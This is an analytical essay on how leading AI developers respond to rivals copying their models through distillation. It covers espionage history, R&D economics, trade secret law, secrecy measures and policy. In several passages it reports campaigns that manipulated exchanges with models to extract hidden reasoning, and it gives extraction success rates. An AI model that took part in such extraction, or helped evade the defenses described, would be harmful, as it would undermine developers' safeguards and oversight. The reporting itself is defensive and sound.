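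The spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had worked on the American atomic bomb during the war. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, which draws on historians of the Soviet program and on Soviet intelligence records, Soviet scientists received the American design for a plutonium bomb from two separate spies, which reassured them that it wasn't a trick, and they copied it for their first bomb. The design was especially useful because the Western allies had bought up most of the world's good uranium ore, and the remaining ore could be turned into plutonium more cheaply than into the enriched uranium that a simpler bomb would have needed. Even without spying, the Soviet Union could probably have built a bomb within a few years.

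The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, and Truman announced it on 23 September. The American government then argued for four months over whether to respond with a hydrogen bomb, which could be far more powerful. In October, the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash program. On 31 January 1950, Truman directed the commission to continue work on the weapon. By the usual account of that day's meeting, he asked whether the Soviets could build one, heard that they could, and concluded that there was no choice. He was weighing going ahead against holding off, which might have left the Soviet Union as the only country with a hydrogen bomb.

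Fuchs's confession came too late to explain much of this. British and American intelligence had identified him as a spy in 1949 by decoding Soviet cables, but he denied it until 24 January 1950, when he confessed to a British interrogator. The British arrested him on 2 February, and the public learned of it the next day. David Lilienthal, who chaired the commission and sat on the three-man committee advising Truman, recorded hearing the news in early February, after the decision. Other officials may have known of the suspicions earlier, and one of them could have told Truman. But the test had started the argument months before, and it gave supporters of the hydrogen bomb enough evidence that the Soviets were close behind.

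Spying still affected the January decision indirectly, by helping the Soviets test a bomb sooner. The American government responded to a lead that was shorter than it had expected, and Truman didn't need to know about the spies for this to happen.

By March, everyone involved knew about Fuchs. A Pentagon study written two weeks after his arrest raised the possibility that the Soviets had started on a hydrogen bomb years earlier and might already be producing one. In late February, the Joint Chiefs of Staff called for all-out development of the bomb and of the means to produce and deliver it. On 10 March, Truman made the program a matter of the highest urgency and told the commission to prepare for production, although nobody yet knew how to make a hydrogen bomb work.

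Knowledge of the copying probably had its clearest effect here, because it gave officials a specific reason to think the Soviet program was further along than the test had suggested. The size of the effect is harder to establish. Supporters of the hydrogen bomb had wanted a bigger program since the autumn, and Truman had already agreed in principle in January, so a similar order might have followed within months anyway.

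The fear was also exaggerated. Fuchs had left the American laboratory in 1946, and the hydrogen bomb design its scientists were then considering turned out not to work. American scientists did not find a workable design until 1951. The officials who pressed for more speed in early 1950 were guessing at what the Soviets had done with Fuchs's information, and they greatly overestimated its value.

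## What companies have done when copying became easier or harder

Copying can make a company spend less on research or try harder to stay ahead, and we can't tell from theory which effect is larger for a particular company. Companies in other industries have dealt with copying for far longer than AI developers have. Economists have asked research managers in those industries how they deal with it, and have measured what changed when American states strengthened legal protection for trade secrets.

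### How companies protect their research

The best-known survey is *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987). It covered 650 senior research managers at American companies in 130 lines of business. The managers rated how well various methods protect the advantage a typical company in their industry gets from a new process or product, on a scale from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective).

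| Method | Average rating for new processes | Average rating for new products |
|---|---|---|
| Being ahead in time | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Getting better and cheaper quickly through practice | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Sales and service | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| Secrecy | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Patents that prevent copying | 3.5 | 4.3 |

Secrecy protects processes better than products because a company can hide how it makes something, but not the product itself once customers have it. Similarly, an AI developer can hide its training methods, but a follower can query the model it sells.

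The ratings are opinions on a scale with no fixed meaning, and managers in the same industry often disagreed. The sample also left out companies without publicly traded shares, so it included few start-ups. But in a 1994 survey published in 2000, Cohen, Nelson and Walsh also found that managers put secrecy and being early near the top.

The ratings show what managers think works, not what a company does when its lead gets shorter. A company whose managers rate lead time highly might hurry to restore its lead, or might decide that a short lead isn't worth paying for.

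### How fast and how cheaply rivals could copy

Mansfield (1985) collected data from 100 American firms for *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* On average, rivals knew within 12 to 18 months that a firm had decided to develop something. They knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year.

Rivals then needed more time to make a competing version. Levin and colleagues asked managers how long it would take to duplicate a major unpatented new product well enough to significantly affect the market. In 89 of 129 lines of business, the typical answer was one to three years. For an ordinary unpatented product, the typical answer was a year or less in 85 of the 129. Managers also thought that only three to five firms could typically duplicate a major innovation. Most innovators therefore faced only a few capable copiers, which is much less discouraging than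 a market in which anyone can copy.

Copying was also expensive. In 1981, Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner published a study of 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the northeastern United States. They counted everything an imitator would spend to bring its own version to market, including research, factories and marketing. Mansfield later summarized the results in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*. On average, imitating a product cost about 65% as much as developing it and took about 70% as long, but the cost varied widely. For about half the products, the imitator's cost was either below 40% of the innovator's or above 90%. For one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as innovation, often because the innovator had practical know-how that its rivals lacked.

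Patents didn't make imitation much harder. Imitators copied 60% of the successful patented products within four years, and firms estimated that a patent typically raised the cost of imitation by 11%. Mansfield concluded that companies routinely launched products that others could copy for about two thirds of the original cost. Companies in this sample did so mainly because they expected to profit even if imitators appeared within a few years.

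This is good evidence that ordinary copying doesn't stop innovation. It is weaker evidence about how much innovation copying prevents, because the sample included only products that companies had decided to launch, not projects they had dropped for fear of imitators. For 14 of the 48 products, no imitator had appeared yet, so the figures came from the innovating firm's own estimates.

AI developers may also be copied faster than any of these firms were. MiniMax began copying a new Claude model within a day of its release, although turning the model's answers into a product took longer. If a follower can sell a good copy within a few months, a leader can't count on the one to three years of protection that major products had in the 1980s.

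### Do industries that leak more do less research?

If copying discourages research, companies should do less research in industries where they can't protect the results. Levin, Cohen and Mowery tested this with the survey ratings. In industries with at least one effective way to protect research, companies introduced new products and processes faster, but they didn't clearly spend a larger share of sales on research. A follow-up study with more detailed spending data found a clearer link between research and a set of industry conditions that included protection.

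Levin and colleagues suggested that good protection against copying might bring more innovation without more spending. Some research is aimed at imitating rivals, and better protection makes that research less worthwhile. Companies may therefore shift spending from imitation to invention, while the total barely changes. In that case, an AI industry's total research spending could stay almost the same even if the leader's work changed a lot.

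Leaks can also increase research. Cohen and Levinthal argued in 1989 that companies do research partly so that they can understand and use what others discover. A company without its own researchers can read a rival's paper and still be unable to use it. The managers in the 1987 survey agreed, on average, rating their own research as the most effective way to learn about a rival's technology, ahead of taking apart its products or hiring its staff.

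Cohen and Walsh (2000), in *R&D Spillovers, Appropriability and R&D Intensity*, tried to separate this benefit of leaks from the harm. They compared 54 manufacturing industries using the 1994 survey, which 1,489 research directors completed. Companies spent more of their sales revenue on research where protection was more effective, as the classic theory predicts, and also where more information came in from rivals. The result for incoming information was stronger, and the result for protection depended more on the statistical method.

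Cohen and Walsh measured incoming information by the share of respondents in an industry who said that information from rivals had suggested new research projects. Industries that start a lot of projects could score highly on this measure even if leaks had no effect on their spending. Cohen and Walsh used a set of linked equations to separate cause from effect, but 54 industries is a small sample for such a complicated model, and they acknowledged that some of their results varied with the method.

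Even if the result is right, it is about companies that receive information as well as lose it. But a leading AI developer may learn very little from a follower that mostly reproduces the answers of the leader's models.

### The gain to other firms and the loss to rivals

One firm's research gives other firms knowledge they can use, but it also takes customers from those that sell similar products. These two effects are hard to tell apart because firms that use the same technology often compete with each other.

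Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated the effects by measuring how similar firms' technologies were, based on the fields of their patents, and how much their markets overlapped, based on the industries they sold in. A firm should benefit from the knowledge produced when firms with similar technology do more research, but it should lose business when its competitors do more. The data, described in an earlier version of the study, covered American firms from 1980 to 2001.

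A simple comparison could mislead, because a promising new technology would lead all the firms near it to do more research and earn more. Bloom and colleagues therefore used changes in federal and state tax incentives that made research cheaper for some firms than for others. They found that the gain from shared knowledge was considerably larger than the loss to competitors, and that the total return to society from research was at least twice the return to the firm that paid for it. *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2019) found that these effects were as large in the 2010s as in the mid-1980s.

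Mansfield found a similar ratio in the 1970s using a very different method. He and his coworkers estimated how much each of 17 industrial innovations had benefited everyone it affected, including customers. The median return was 56% a year to society and 25% to the innovator.

Both results support Arrow's view that companies do less research than would be best for everyone, but they don't show how much more a company would do if it could keep a larger share of the benefits. A company that earns an attractive 25% return on most of its projects may have little reason to drop any of them just because someone else earns more. Bloom and colleagues also measured how a firm's research affects its neighbors, not how a leader responds when it discovers it is being copied. Studies of legal changes come closer to measuring that response.

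### When states strengthened trade secret law

In 1979, American legal experts published a model law called the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, and most states adopted it over the following decades. It protects information that is valuable because others don't know it, as long as its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret. Because states adopted it at different times, researchers can compare companies in states that already had the law with those in states that didn't.

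In *Law and Innovation*, Png (2017) found that the Uniform Trade Secrets Act was associated with higher research spending between 1979 and 1998 at larger companies and in high-tech industries. The average pharmaceutical company spent 3.2% more on research, and the average maker of computers and office equipment spent 3.1% more. Makers of soap and of industrial machinery showed no significant change.

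This is the most relevant estimate of how much protection affects spending. The effect is small, but copying itself may have a larger one, because a state law stops only some copying and companies already had some protection from earlier court decisions. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's two-firm model, with the numbers used earlier and each firm learning from the other, research rises by 3% if the share that leaks falls from 50% to about 45%. In that model, a law that stopped a tenth of the leaks would be enough to produce Png's result, and ending all copying would have a much larger effect.

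In *Trade secrets and innovation* (2018), Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay found an apparently opposite result for a different legal change. They studied the "inevitable disclosure" doctrine, which lets a court stop someone from taking a job with a competitor if the work would inevitably make them use their old employer's secrets. In the leading case, William Redmond, a sports drink manager, left PepsiCo for its competitor Quaker in 1994. He had no contract that barred him from joining a competitor, and he had promised Quaker not to reveal anyone else's secrets, but a court still kept him out of the new job for about five months.

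Contigiani and colleagues followed 353,889 American inventors from 1976 to 2003. They compared how inventors' patents changed after their state's courts accepted the doctrine with how patents changed in other states over the same years. They weighted each patent by how often later patents cited it, so important inventions counted more. Two to four years after the change, inventors' output by this measure was 4% to 6% lower. In Illinois, where the PepsiCo case took place, it was about 7% lower than in seven other Midwestern states.

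The estimate for five years after the change was about the same size but no longer statistically significant. Fewer inventors remained in the data by then, and some may have adjusted to the law. The two-year estimate also depends on fewer people than the sample size suggests, because only 23,527 inventors, from a few states, experienced a change in the law and stayed in the data long enough to count.

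### How research can rise while patents fall

Png measured what companies spend, while Contigiani and colleagues measured patents. To get a patent, a company has to publish its invention. When the law protects secrets better, companies have less reason to publish, so the number of patents can fall even if the number of inventions doesn't.

In *Secrecy and Patents* (2017), Png studied the same state laws and found such a fall. One year after a state adopted the act, its companies had 38.6% fewer patents than they would otherwise have had, though the effect was smaller in later years. Suppose a company makes 100 inventions a year and patents 50 of them. If the law leads it to make 3% more inventions and file 38.6% fewer patents, it will make 103 inventions and patent about 31, so anyone who judged its research by its patents would wrongly conclude that it had shrunk sharply.

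The bias is largest for research on processes. *Visibility of Technology and Cumulative Innovation* (Ganglmair and Reimers, 2024) found that stronger trade secret protection reduced patents on processes the most. A company can use a process out of sight, whereas customers and rivals can examine a product.

Secrecy explains only part of the fall that Contigiani and colleagues found. Inventors' output also fell in a group of cases where companies were unlikely to replace patents with secrecy. The evidence best fitted a weakening of inventors' own incentives. Inventors who can easily move to a competitor gain from a strong record because other employers will bid for their work, but they gain less if a court can block the move. The researchers found no support for another explanation, that inventors have fewer good ideas when people move between companies less often.

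The same company may therefore spend more on research because its secrets are safer, but get less from each researcher because its staff have less to gain by excelling. The Uniform Trade Secrets Act gives a company a remedy against someone who misuses its secrets, while the inevitable disclosure doctrine restricts people who may have done nothing wrong. An AI leader would probably get the benefit of the Act without the drawback of the doctrine, since courts in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, have ruled against the doctrine.

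These studies have two further limits as a guide to AI. Both legal changes made copying harder, so applying the results to easier copying means assuming that companies respond about equally in both directions. A leader that has already built data centers and hired researchers may be slow to cut back, even if better protection would have made it expand. Trade secret law also doesn't generally stop a rival from buying a product and working out how it was made. Distillation is more like that than like hiring away an engineer who knows the secret, although the fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported make the legal position less clear.

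### What AI developers did after they found copying

The leading AI developers have not visibly cut back since they began to report copying. OpenAI released GPT-5 after raising concerns about DeepSeek, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 after describing the three copying campaigns. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft raised their combined AI commitments by 46% in 2025.

This rules out a large and immediate retreat, but hardly anything else. If copying had made those four companies spend 3% less than they otherwise would have, about the size of the effect Png found, their spending would have grown by 46% instead of about 50%, and nobody could tell from the total. A 3% increase caused by a fiercer race would be just as hard to see. Of the four companies, only Alphabet, which owns Google, is among the three developers that reported copying in February 2026.

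A leader that released models faster in 2026 may have been responding to other changes that happened at the same time, rather than to copying. Demand for AI grew quickly, and investors gave developers enormous sums to meet it. American developers were also competing hard with one another. DeepSeek's R1 model, which prompted OpenAI's complaints, was strong and cheap enough to put pressure on OpenAI even if DeepSeek had copied nothing.

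Contigiani and colleagues could compare inventors in Illinois with inventors in Missouri, where the law hadn't changed. AI has no such comparison group, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reported copying within two weeks of each other, and no similar developer was free of it. A better test would need copying to become harder for only one leading developer, for example because it found a reliable way to stop distillation before its competitors did. Even then, researchers would have to know what each developer spent on research, excluding the computing power it used to serve customers.

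For now, the older studies are the best guide to the size of the response. They suggest that companies do somewhat more research when they can better protect their results, at least if they are large and in high-tech industries, and that most research stays profitable despite the usual amount of copying. They offer no direct evidence that a company speeds up when it learns it is being copied, mainly because they measured spending, patents and managers' opinions rather than speed. The British evidence on competition suggests that some companies would speed up, particularly if their rivals were close behind.

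In the trade secret studies, when states strengthened the law, companies changed how they protected their research far more than how much research they did. AI developers might respond to distillation in a similar way, which would be easy to miss in their budgets. But distillation could have a larger effect on AI research than these laws had.

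## Moving value into secrets that are harder to copy

A leading AI developer that knows followers are copying it could keep the same research budget but spend more of it on things that never leave the company, such as training data, the software that turns data into a model, or a model that only its own staff use. It could also invest in close ties to customers, which are hard to use elsewhere, or in large data centers, which are impossible to copy.

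Suppose the leader can afford one of two $1 billion projects. The first would improve its model's answers, and the second would build the current model into large customers' own systems. Without copying, the first would earn $1.6 billion and the second $1.3 billion. If followers take 40% of the value of the first and 10% of the second, the leader keeps $0.96 billion from the first and $1.17 billion from the second. Copying therefore shifts the leader's choice from the first project to the second, while its total spending stays at $1 billion.

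### How much to reveal

A company rarely gains by hiding everything. Customers and investors want evidence that a new technology works, and a patent application must describe the invention. A company may also want its rivals to know how strong it is, because a rival that expects tough competition will plan to produce less. Anton and Yao (2004), in *Little patents and big secrets*, modeled how much a company should reveal when the law protects its invention only weakly.

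In their model, an innovator finds a way to lower its unit cost, and only the innovator knows by how much. It decides how much of the method to disclose and whether to patent it. A follower can then use whatever the innovator disclosed, but may have to pay damages if the innovator has a patent. Finally, the two firms compete by choosing how much to produce. Disclosure proves that the innovator's costs are low, since nobody can disclose a method they don't have. It also gives the follower a cheaper way to produce.

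The table applies their formulas to an example in which the old method costs 40 per unit, the price is 100 − Q, and a follower that copies a patented method expects to pay 10% of its revenue in damages.

| Innovator's saving per unit | Saving it discloses | Saving it hides | Does it patent? | Does the follower copy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 10 | 7.0 | 3.0 | Yes | Yes, and risks damages |
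| 30 | 9.5 | 20.5 | No | Yes, without risk |

If the innovation saves less than about 4.5 per unit, copying it isn't worth the legal risk, so the innovator can disclose everything. If it saves more, the follower copies whatever it can see, and the innovator withholds part of the method. If the saving is above about 20, the innovator also forgoes a patent. Only a firm with a large hidden advantage can afford to give up patent damages, so forgoing the patent convinces the follower that the innovator is strong and lets the innovator disclose less. Innovators forgo patents only when legal protection is weak. If expected damages were more than a third of the follower's revenue, every innovator in the model would patent.

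Anton and Yao suggest the Ford Motor Company may have behaved this way. Between 1913 and 1915, Ford let journalists write at length about its new moving assembly line, which it had not patented. One series of articles became a 440-page book. But the articles left out some of what a competitor would have needed to make the system work, and may have shown competitors that Ford's costs were too low to compete with.

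An AI developer can prove its strength without describing its methods, by publishing a model's test scores and letting people try it. Anton and Yao's model of Ford's problem therefore suggests that a leading developer would be open about minor techniques and very secretive about a major advance in training. But Anton and Yao assume that whatever the innovator hides stays hidden, whereas an AI developer that lets people try its model also gives them answers they can use to train their own models.

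### Research that is worth little on its own

A company can make copying less harmful by exposing only work that depends on something it keeps to itself. *Conducting R&D in Countries With Weak Intellectual Property Rights Protection* (Zhao, 2006) used this idea to explain why American companies such as Microsoft and Intel opened research laboratories in China, where they couldn't rely on the law to protect the results.

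Zhao interviewed researchers and managers at laboratories in Beijing and Shanghai in 2002 and asked whether they worried about theft. Some answered that outsiders didn't have the expertise to steal their work. Others asked why anyone would want to steal it; Intel's laboratory, for example, was developing basic software for Intel's own chips. When a project got close to becoming a product, companies either watched it more closely or moved it to another country.

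In Zhao's model, a company can profit from developing a technology abroad, where copying is more likely, if that technology is worth little without another one kept at home. Suppose two technologies are worth $100 million to a company that has both, but only $15 million each on their own. The company loses $15 million if rivals copy one and $100 million if they copy both. The chance of copying is 10% for a technology developed at home and 60% for one developed abroad. The expected loss is $3.7 million with both at home, $43.2 million with both abroad, and $14.7 million with one in each place. Developing one abroad therefore adds $11 million to the expected loss compared with keeping both at home. That is worthwhile if cheaper researchers save more than $11 million plus the cost of working across borders. If the technology sent abroad were worth $60 million on its own, the move would add about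 $31 million to the expected loss.

To test the idea, Zhao examined American companies' patents from 1993 to 2001. The sample had 1,567 companies, of which 227 had developed at least one patent mainly in one of 34 countries with weak protection. If work done in those countries depends on the rest of the company, later patents that build on it should come more often from the same company. A draft of the study, *Doing R&D in Countries with Weak IPR Protection*, gives these averages for the 227 companies:

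| Where inventors developed the patent | Share of later citations that came from the same company |
|---|---|
| Countries with weak protection | 19.1% |
| Other foreign countries | 16.1% |
| United States | 20.5% |

Companies usually cite their foreign patents less than their American ones, because knowledge is harder to share over distance. In countries with weak protection, this difference almost disappeared. After allowing for differences between companies and years, patents from these countries received about 20% more of their citations from the same company than other foreign patents did. Inventors in these countries also worked more closely with colleagues elsewhere. In Zhao's earlier draft, 62% of patents with an inventor in a weakly protected country also had one in another country, compared with 44% for other foreign countries.

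These results fit the theory but don't prove that companies were guarding against copying. Many of the countries were also less developed, so their inventors may have relied on the parent company because local firms had less to teach them. Zhao acknowledged this, and argued that this reliance would protect the company whatever its cause.

A leading AI developer is in a worse position than Intel was in Beijing because it exposes its model's answers, which are very useful to a follower even without anything else from the leader. The leader can improve its position by selling something less useful for training, such as finished work without the reasoning that produced it.

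### What AI developers have hidden

Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. The Frontier Model Forum calls this reasoning a prime target for distillation, because it reveals how a model gets to its answer. In a later phase of the campaign that Anthropic reported in February 2026, Moonshot AI tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

OpenAI hid the full reasoning of its o1 model from the start, in September 2024, months before it complained about DeepSeek. Its reasons included user experience, competitive advantage and its wish to monitor the reasoning for signs of bad behavior. In 2025, Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, a guide for developers, explained that customers of its Claude 4 models would see only a summary of the reasoning, though they would pay for all of it. The stated purpose was "preventing misuse", which may or may not include distillation.

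By late 2026, both companies were openly citing distillation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September, described a campaign that had begun by early July to extract hidden reasoning. The operators had manipulated their exchanges with the models to get at the reasoning, without breaking any encryption. In November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* set out the company's defenses.

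*OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) summarizes two of these defenses. OpenAI now scans the instructions that a model sends to outside software for reasoning the model has copied into them. If a customer edits an earlier message in a conversation, OpenAI's system deletes the hidden reasoning that followed, so the customer can't use the edit to extract it. In OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

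Hiding a model's exact reasoning seems to make the model harder to copy. OpenAI trained smaller models on coding and defensive security tasks, and those that learned from exact reasoning did better than those that learned from summaries. But a follower can still train on summaries and answers.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods cut the data copiers collect from Claude by 90% to 99%. A 99% cut would have reduced the three campaigns Anthropic reported in February from 16 million exchanges to 160,000. That is still about the size of DeepSeek's campaign, which Anthropic thought serious enough to report. Copiers probably lose less than the cut in data suggests, because they can save their remaining queries for the most useful questions.

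Both companies present these measures as a matter of safety. Anthropic argues that a copied model can gain Claude's abilities without the safeguards against uses such as cyberattacks and weapons development. OpenAI also stresses cybersecurity and national security. These concerns are reasonable, but the measures also protect revenue, so each company would have a reason to adopt them even if it cared only about profit.

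Developers have restricted access to their work in other ways as well, often for reasons that had little to do with copying.

| Measure | Example | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Checking customers' identity | In April 2025, OpenAI introduced identity checks for organizations that wanted its most advanced models | Some developers were breaking its usage policies |
| Regional bans | In September 2025, Anthropic extended its ban on use from China to companies elsewhere with majority Chinese ownership | National security, including the risk of distillation |
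| Limited release | In February 2025, OpenAI at first gave ChatGPT users GPT-4.5 only on its most expensive plan | A shortage of chips |
| Keeping a model internal | In July 2025, OpenAI held back a model that had reached gold-medal level on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad | The model was experimental |
| Publishing less | In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was delaying some papers on generative AI by six months | Competition, according to current and former staff |

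Only Anthropic's ban named distillation. Identity checks also make it harder to open thousands of fraudulent accounts, and a limited release leaves copiers with fewer answers to collect, but neither effect shows that copying motivated these decisions. Google DeepMind's delay is different because a developer chooses to share the ideas it publishes, so a rival that uses them isn't copying in the sense used here. But a developer that is already losing results against its will has less reason to give more away.

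Keeping a model internal is the most complete defense against distillation, but it is expensive. If a model would earn $100 million a month, holding it back for three months costs $300 million in delayed or lost sales. In return, followers start copying it three months later, and the leader's researchers can use it in the meantime to build the next one. The better models become at AI research, the more the leader gains from those three months. But a developer would need time to test a model before selling it even if nobody copied its models, so a gap between its best internal model and its best product is weak evidence that it fears distillation.

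### Which secrets can be protected

Outputs are the hardest asset to protect, because the leader has to hand them over to earn money. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters in July that technology could help solve distillation. The recent results suggest that technology can at least make copying slower and more expensive. It probably can't stop copying entirely while anyone can buy the model's answers, because a customer who wants to train on an answer may ask the same question as one who wants to learn from it.

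Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, argues in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that model weights are easier to protect. He wrote the essay in early 2025 in response to people who think AI companies can't keep their models from skilled state hackers, or that trying would slow research too much. Even a model with only a trillion parameters takes up a few terabytes, and almost nobody needs a copy of it to do their job. Customers and most researchers only need to send the model questions and get answers back. A developer can therefore put the weights in a closely guarded data center and limit how much data can leave.

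Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and a thief can sneak out 1 gigabyte a day without setting off an alarm. The theft would take about five and a half years, by which time the model would be worthless. The same limit wouldn't prevent distillation, which uses answers the developer sends out in its normal business. If an average answer took up 5 kilobytes, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges with Anthropic's models would come to about 65 gigabytes.

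Brundage doubts that companies can protect most of their algorithmic secrets at an acceptable cost. Researchers often change employers, and they can pass on an important idea from memory in a sentence or two. A company may still be able to keep an idea secret for a few months, which could be worth a lot if its lead is only a few months.

Practical skill is harder to pass on than an idea. A team that has trained several large models knows which problems to expect and which experiments to skip, and may never have written most of this down. Such know-how made some of the products in Mansfield's study as expensive to copy as to invent. A competitor can hire one member of the team, but that person may be much less useful without their former colleagues, tools and data.

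A leader that responds to copying by protecting what it can will guard its weights closely, hide its models' reasoning, and rely more on experienced teams. Of these measures, guarding the weights does the least to prevent the copying that leaders have reported, since nearly all of it relied on model outputs. Guarding them would matter more if distillation became so difficult that followers tried to steal the weights instead.

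### What secrecy costs

These changes also burden customers. Anthropic warned that one of them would require some customers to adjust their software, particularly software that rewrites earlier parts of a conversation. According to Anthropic's 2026 documentation, customers never see Claude's raw reasoning and can also turn off the summary. O'Shei objects that people who run AI agents need the reasoning to notice when an agent is going wrong, ideally before it deletes something important. The developer can still monitor the full reasoning, but it may not know what a customer's agent is supposed to be doing.

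Tighter security also slows research. If fewer employees can use the newest model, fewer can improve it. If a company divides its researchers into groups that can't discuss their work, a problem that someone in another group could solve in an afternoon may take weeks. Brundage points out that a company can't accept a security measure that halves its speed, or one that annoys its researchers so much that they leave for a competitor. Requiring everyone to have a government security clearance would be especially damaging, because American AI companies depend on many people who aren't American citizens.

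Tighter security may hinder safety researchers more than most. Much of their work is testing the most capable model available, retraining it to see how its behavior changes, and looking for ways around the systems that monitor it. Some study the model's internal calculations, which can produce enormous amounts of data. A system designed to stop weights from leaving a data center might block that data too, or make researchers wait for approval for each experiment.

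People disagree about how large these costs would be. The strongest level of security is meant to stop most attacks by the most capable states. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks AI companies' safety practices, expects that a company adopting it alone would become less competitive, mainly because it would slow development. The site found that companies' published policies planned for weaker protection, and that Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's policies allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors didn't have similar ones. It also estimated that a company would need a couple of years to reach the strongest level, so the company would have to start before its models were dangerous enough to require it.

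Brundage agrees one company can't afford very strong security for everything, but thinks companies could make security much cheaper by protecting mainly the weights of their most important models and sharing the cost of developing the tools. One such tool is hardware that keeps a model encrypted while it runs, though this didn't yet work well enough for the largest models. Another is freely available software that would let employees query and retrain a model without being able to take it. Each company now has to build much of this for itself. Governments could pay for some of it, since no company would collect the full benefit.

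Sharing would clearly reduce the cost of building the tools, but it would do less about the time researchers lose by using them. Which position is right therefore depends largely on how many researchers can work without direct access to the weights. Brundage is probably right that most people who build products can. It is much less clear whether most of those who study a model's internal workings can, and nobody will know until companies try it. Developers have at least begun to cooperate on preventing the copying of outputs, according to Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*. They have more reason to share defenses than research results, because a follower blocked by one leader can turn to another.

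Keeping models internal also reduces outside scrutiny. Once a model is on sale, thousands of outsiders look for its faults. If only the developer's staff can use it, they may miss problems that outsiders would have found, and they have a stake in the model's success. Rivals and governments may also underestimate what the developer can do, which could make it harder for companies to agree on joint restraint. A developer could reduce these problems by letting a few independent testers use its internal models. That would give followers almost nothing to train on, as long as the testers kept their access secure.

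## Asking government for protection, money or rules

A leader can close a fraudulent account, but it can't fine a company in Beijing or cut off its supply of chips. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* argues that private defenses alone won't deter Chinese developers, because they gain a lot from distillation and lose very little by it. Governments can impose much larger penalties, so a leader that knows it is being copied has good reason to ask them for help.

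### Why companies don't buy enough protection themselves

Even if a leader could punish a copier, its competitors would share the benefit. Suppose investigating and deterring copiers would cost $200 million and save each of four leading developers $80 million. Together they would save $320 million, but none would pay for it alone.

A company also has too little reason to protect its weights from foreign states. Suppose it could spend $500 million to cut the chance of a theft by 10 percentage points. If a theft would cost the company $2 billion, the protection is worth only $200 million to it. If the thief would also do $10 billion of damage to other people, for example through cyberattacks, the protection is worth $1.2 billion to society as a whole. The company still won't buy it, because the protection costs more than the company's own share of the benefit.

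*Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, adds that companies lack the intelligence and legal powers to stop state hackers. It cites experts who think nobody can currently use commercial products alone to defend an internet-connected system against a state. It proposes that intelligence agencies warn developers quickly when a state targets them, and that one federal agency take charge of helping the industry with security.

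### Paying for research instead of stopping the copying

A government could also let the copying continue and subsidize the research it discourages. The economist Michael Spence made the case for this in *Cost Reduction, Competition, and Industry Performance* (1984). In his model, when research leaks to rivals, each firm has less incentive to do it, but the industry as a whole progresses more cheaply because firms don't have to repeat each other's work. A subsidy can restore the incentive while keeping that saving, which would be lost if the government stopped the leaks.

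In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's two-firm model, with the numbers used earlier, a full leak cut each firm's research from 28.6 units to 14.3. If the government paid 39% of both firms' research costs, each would do 28.6 units again. Each would also use the other's results, so unit costs would fall by 57.1, twice as much as with no leak. The subsidies would cost about 635, and customers would gain about 1,800 from lower prices.

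The case for a subsidy is weaker when the copier is foreign. If all of the leader's research leaks, each additional unit of it raises the copier's output as much as the leader's. An American subsidy would therefore also help Chinese competitors, although American customers would still benefit from better or cheaper products.

Governments may subsidize research anyway, to win business from other countries. *International R&D Rivalry and Industrial Strategy* (Barbara Spencer and James Brander, 1983) models firms from two countries that compete in export markets, where each government can pay part of its own firm's research costs. The table applies the idea to the same two firms with no leaks. It counts each firm's profit minus the subsidy it received and leaves out customers because they live elsewhere.

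| Who pays 20% of its firm's research costs? | Net gain to the first country | Net gain to the second country |
|---|---|---|
| Neither government | 1,020 | 1,020 |
| Only the first | 1,100 | 500 |
| Both governments | 651 | 651 |

Each government does better by subsidizing, whatever the other does, but both countries end up worse off when both subsidize than if neither did. If the United States paid its leading AI developers to stay ahead, China would have more reason to pay its followers to catch up, and both would race harder.

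### Slowing the follower and helping leaders cooperate

Limits on chip sales slow a follower whether or not it copies. Suppose a follower gains 2 points of capability a month. If 1.5 of them come from copying, a ban on distillation that ends the copying leaves the follower with 0.5. If only 0.5 come from copying, the follower still gains 1.5. Chip limits that halve its progress leave it with 1 point in both cases. A leader that doesn't know how much copying helps its rivals can therefore be more confident in chip limits than in a ban.

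Chip limits also cost AI developers little because other companies lose the sales. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia made $2.4 billion last quarter from selling less advanced chips in China. ASML, a Dutch company that makes chipmaking machines, expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China. Chips that Nvidia can't sell in China might also become available to American developers.

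Letting leading AI developers cooperate against copying would cost the government almost nothing. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) said that companies already share some information about distillation under a 2015 cybersecurity law. But their lawyers advise them to limit this sharing because it might break antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. Toner, who served on OpenAI's board until 2023, asked the Justice Department to tell companies clearly what they may share.

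In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that antitrust law shouldn't prevent companies from sharing information about cyberattacks, and Congress wrote that protection into law a year later. An article in Just Security cites this precedent and proposes the same two steps for distillation.

### What the leaders asked for and what they got

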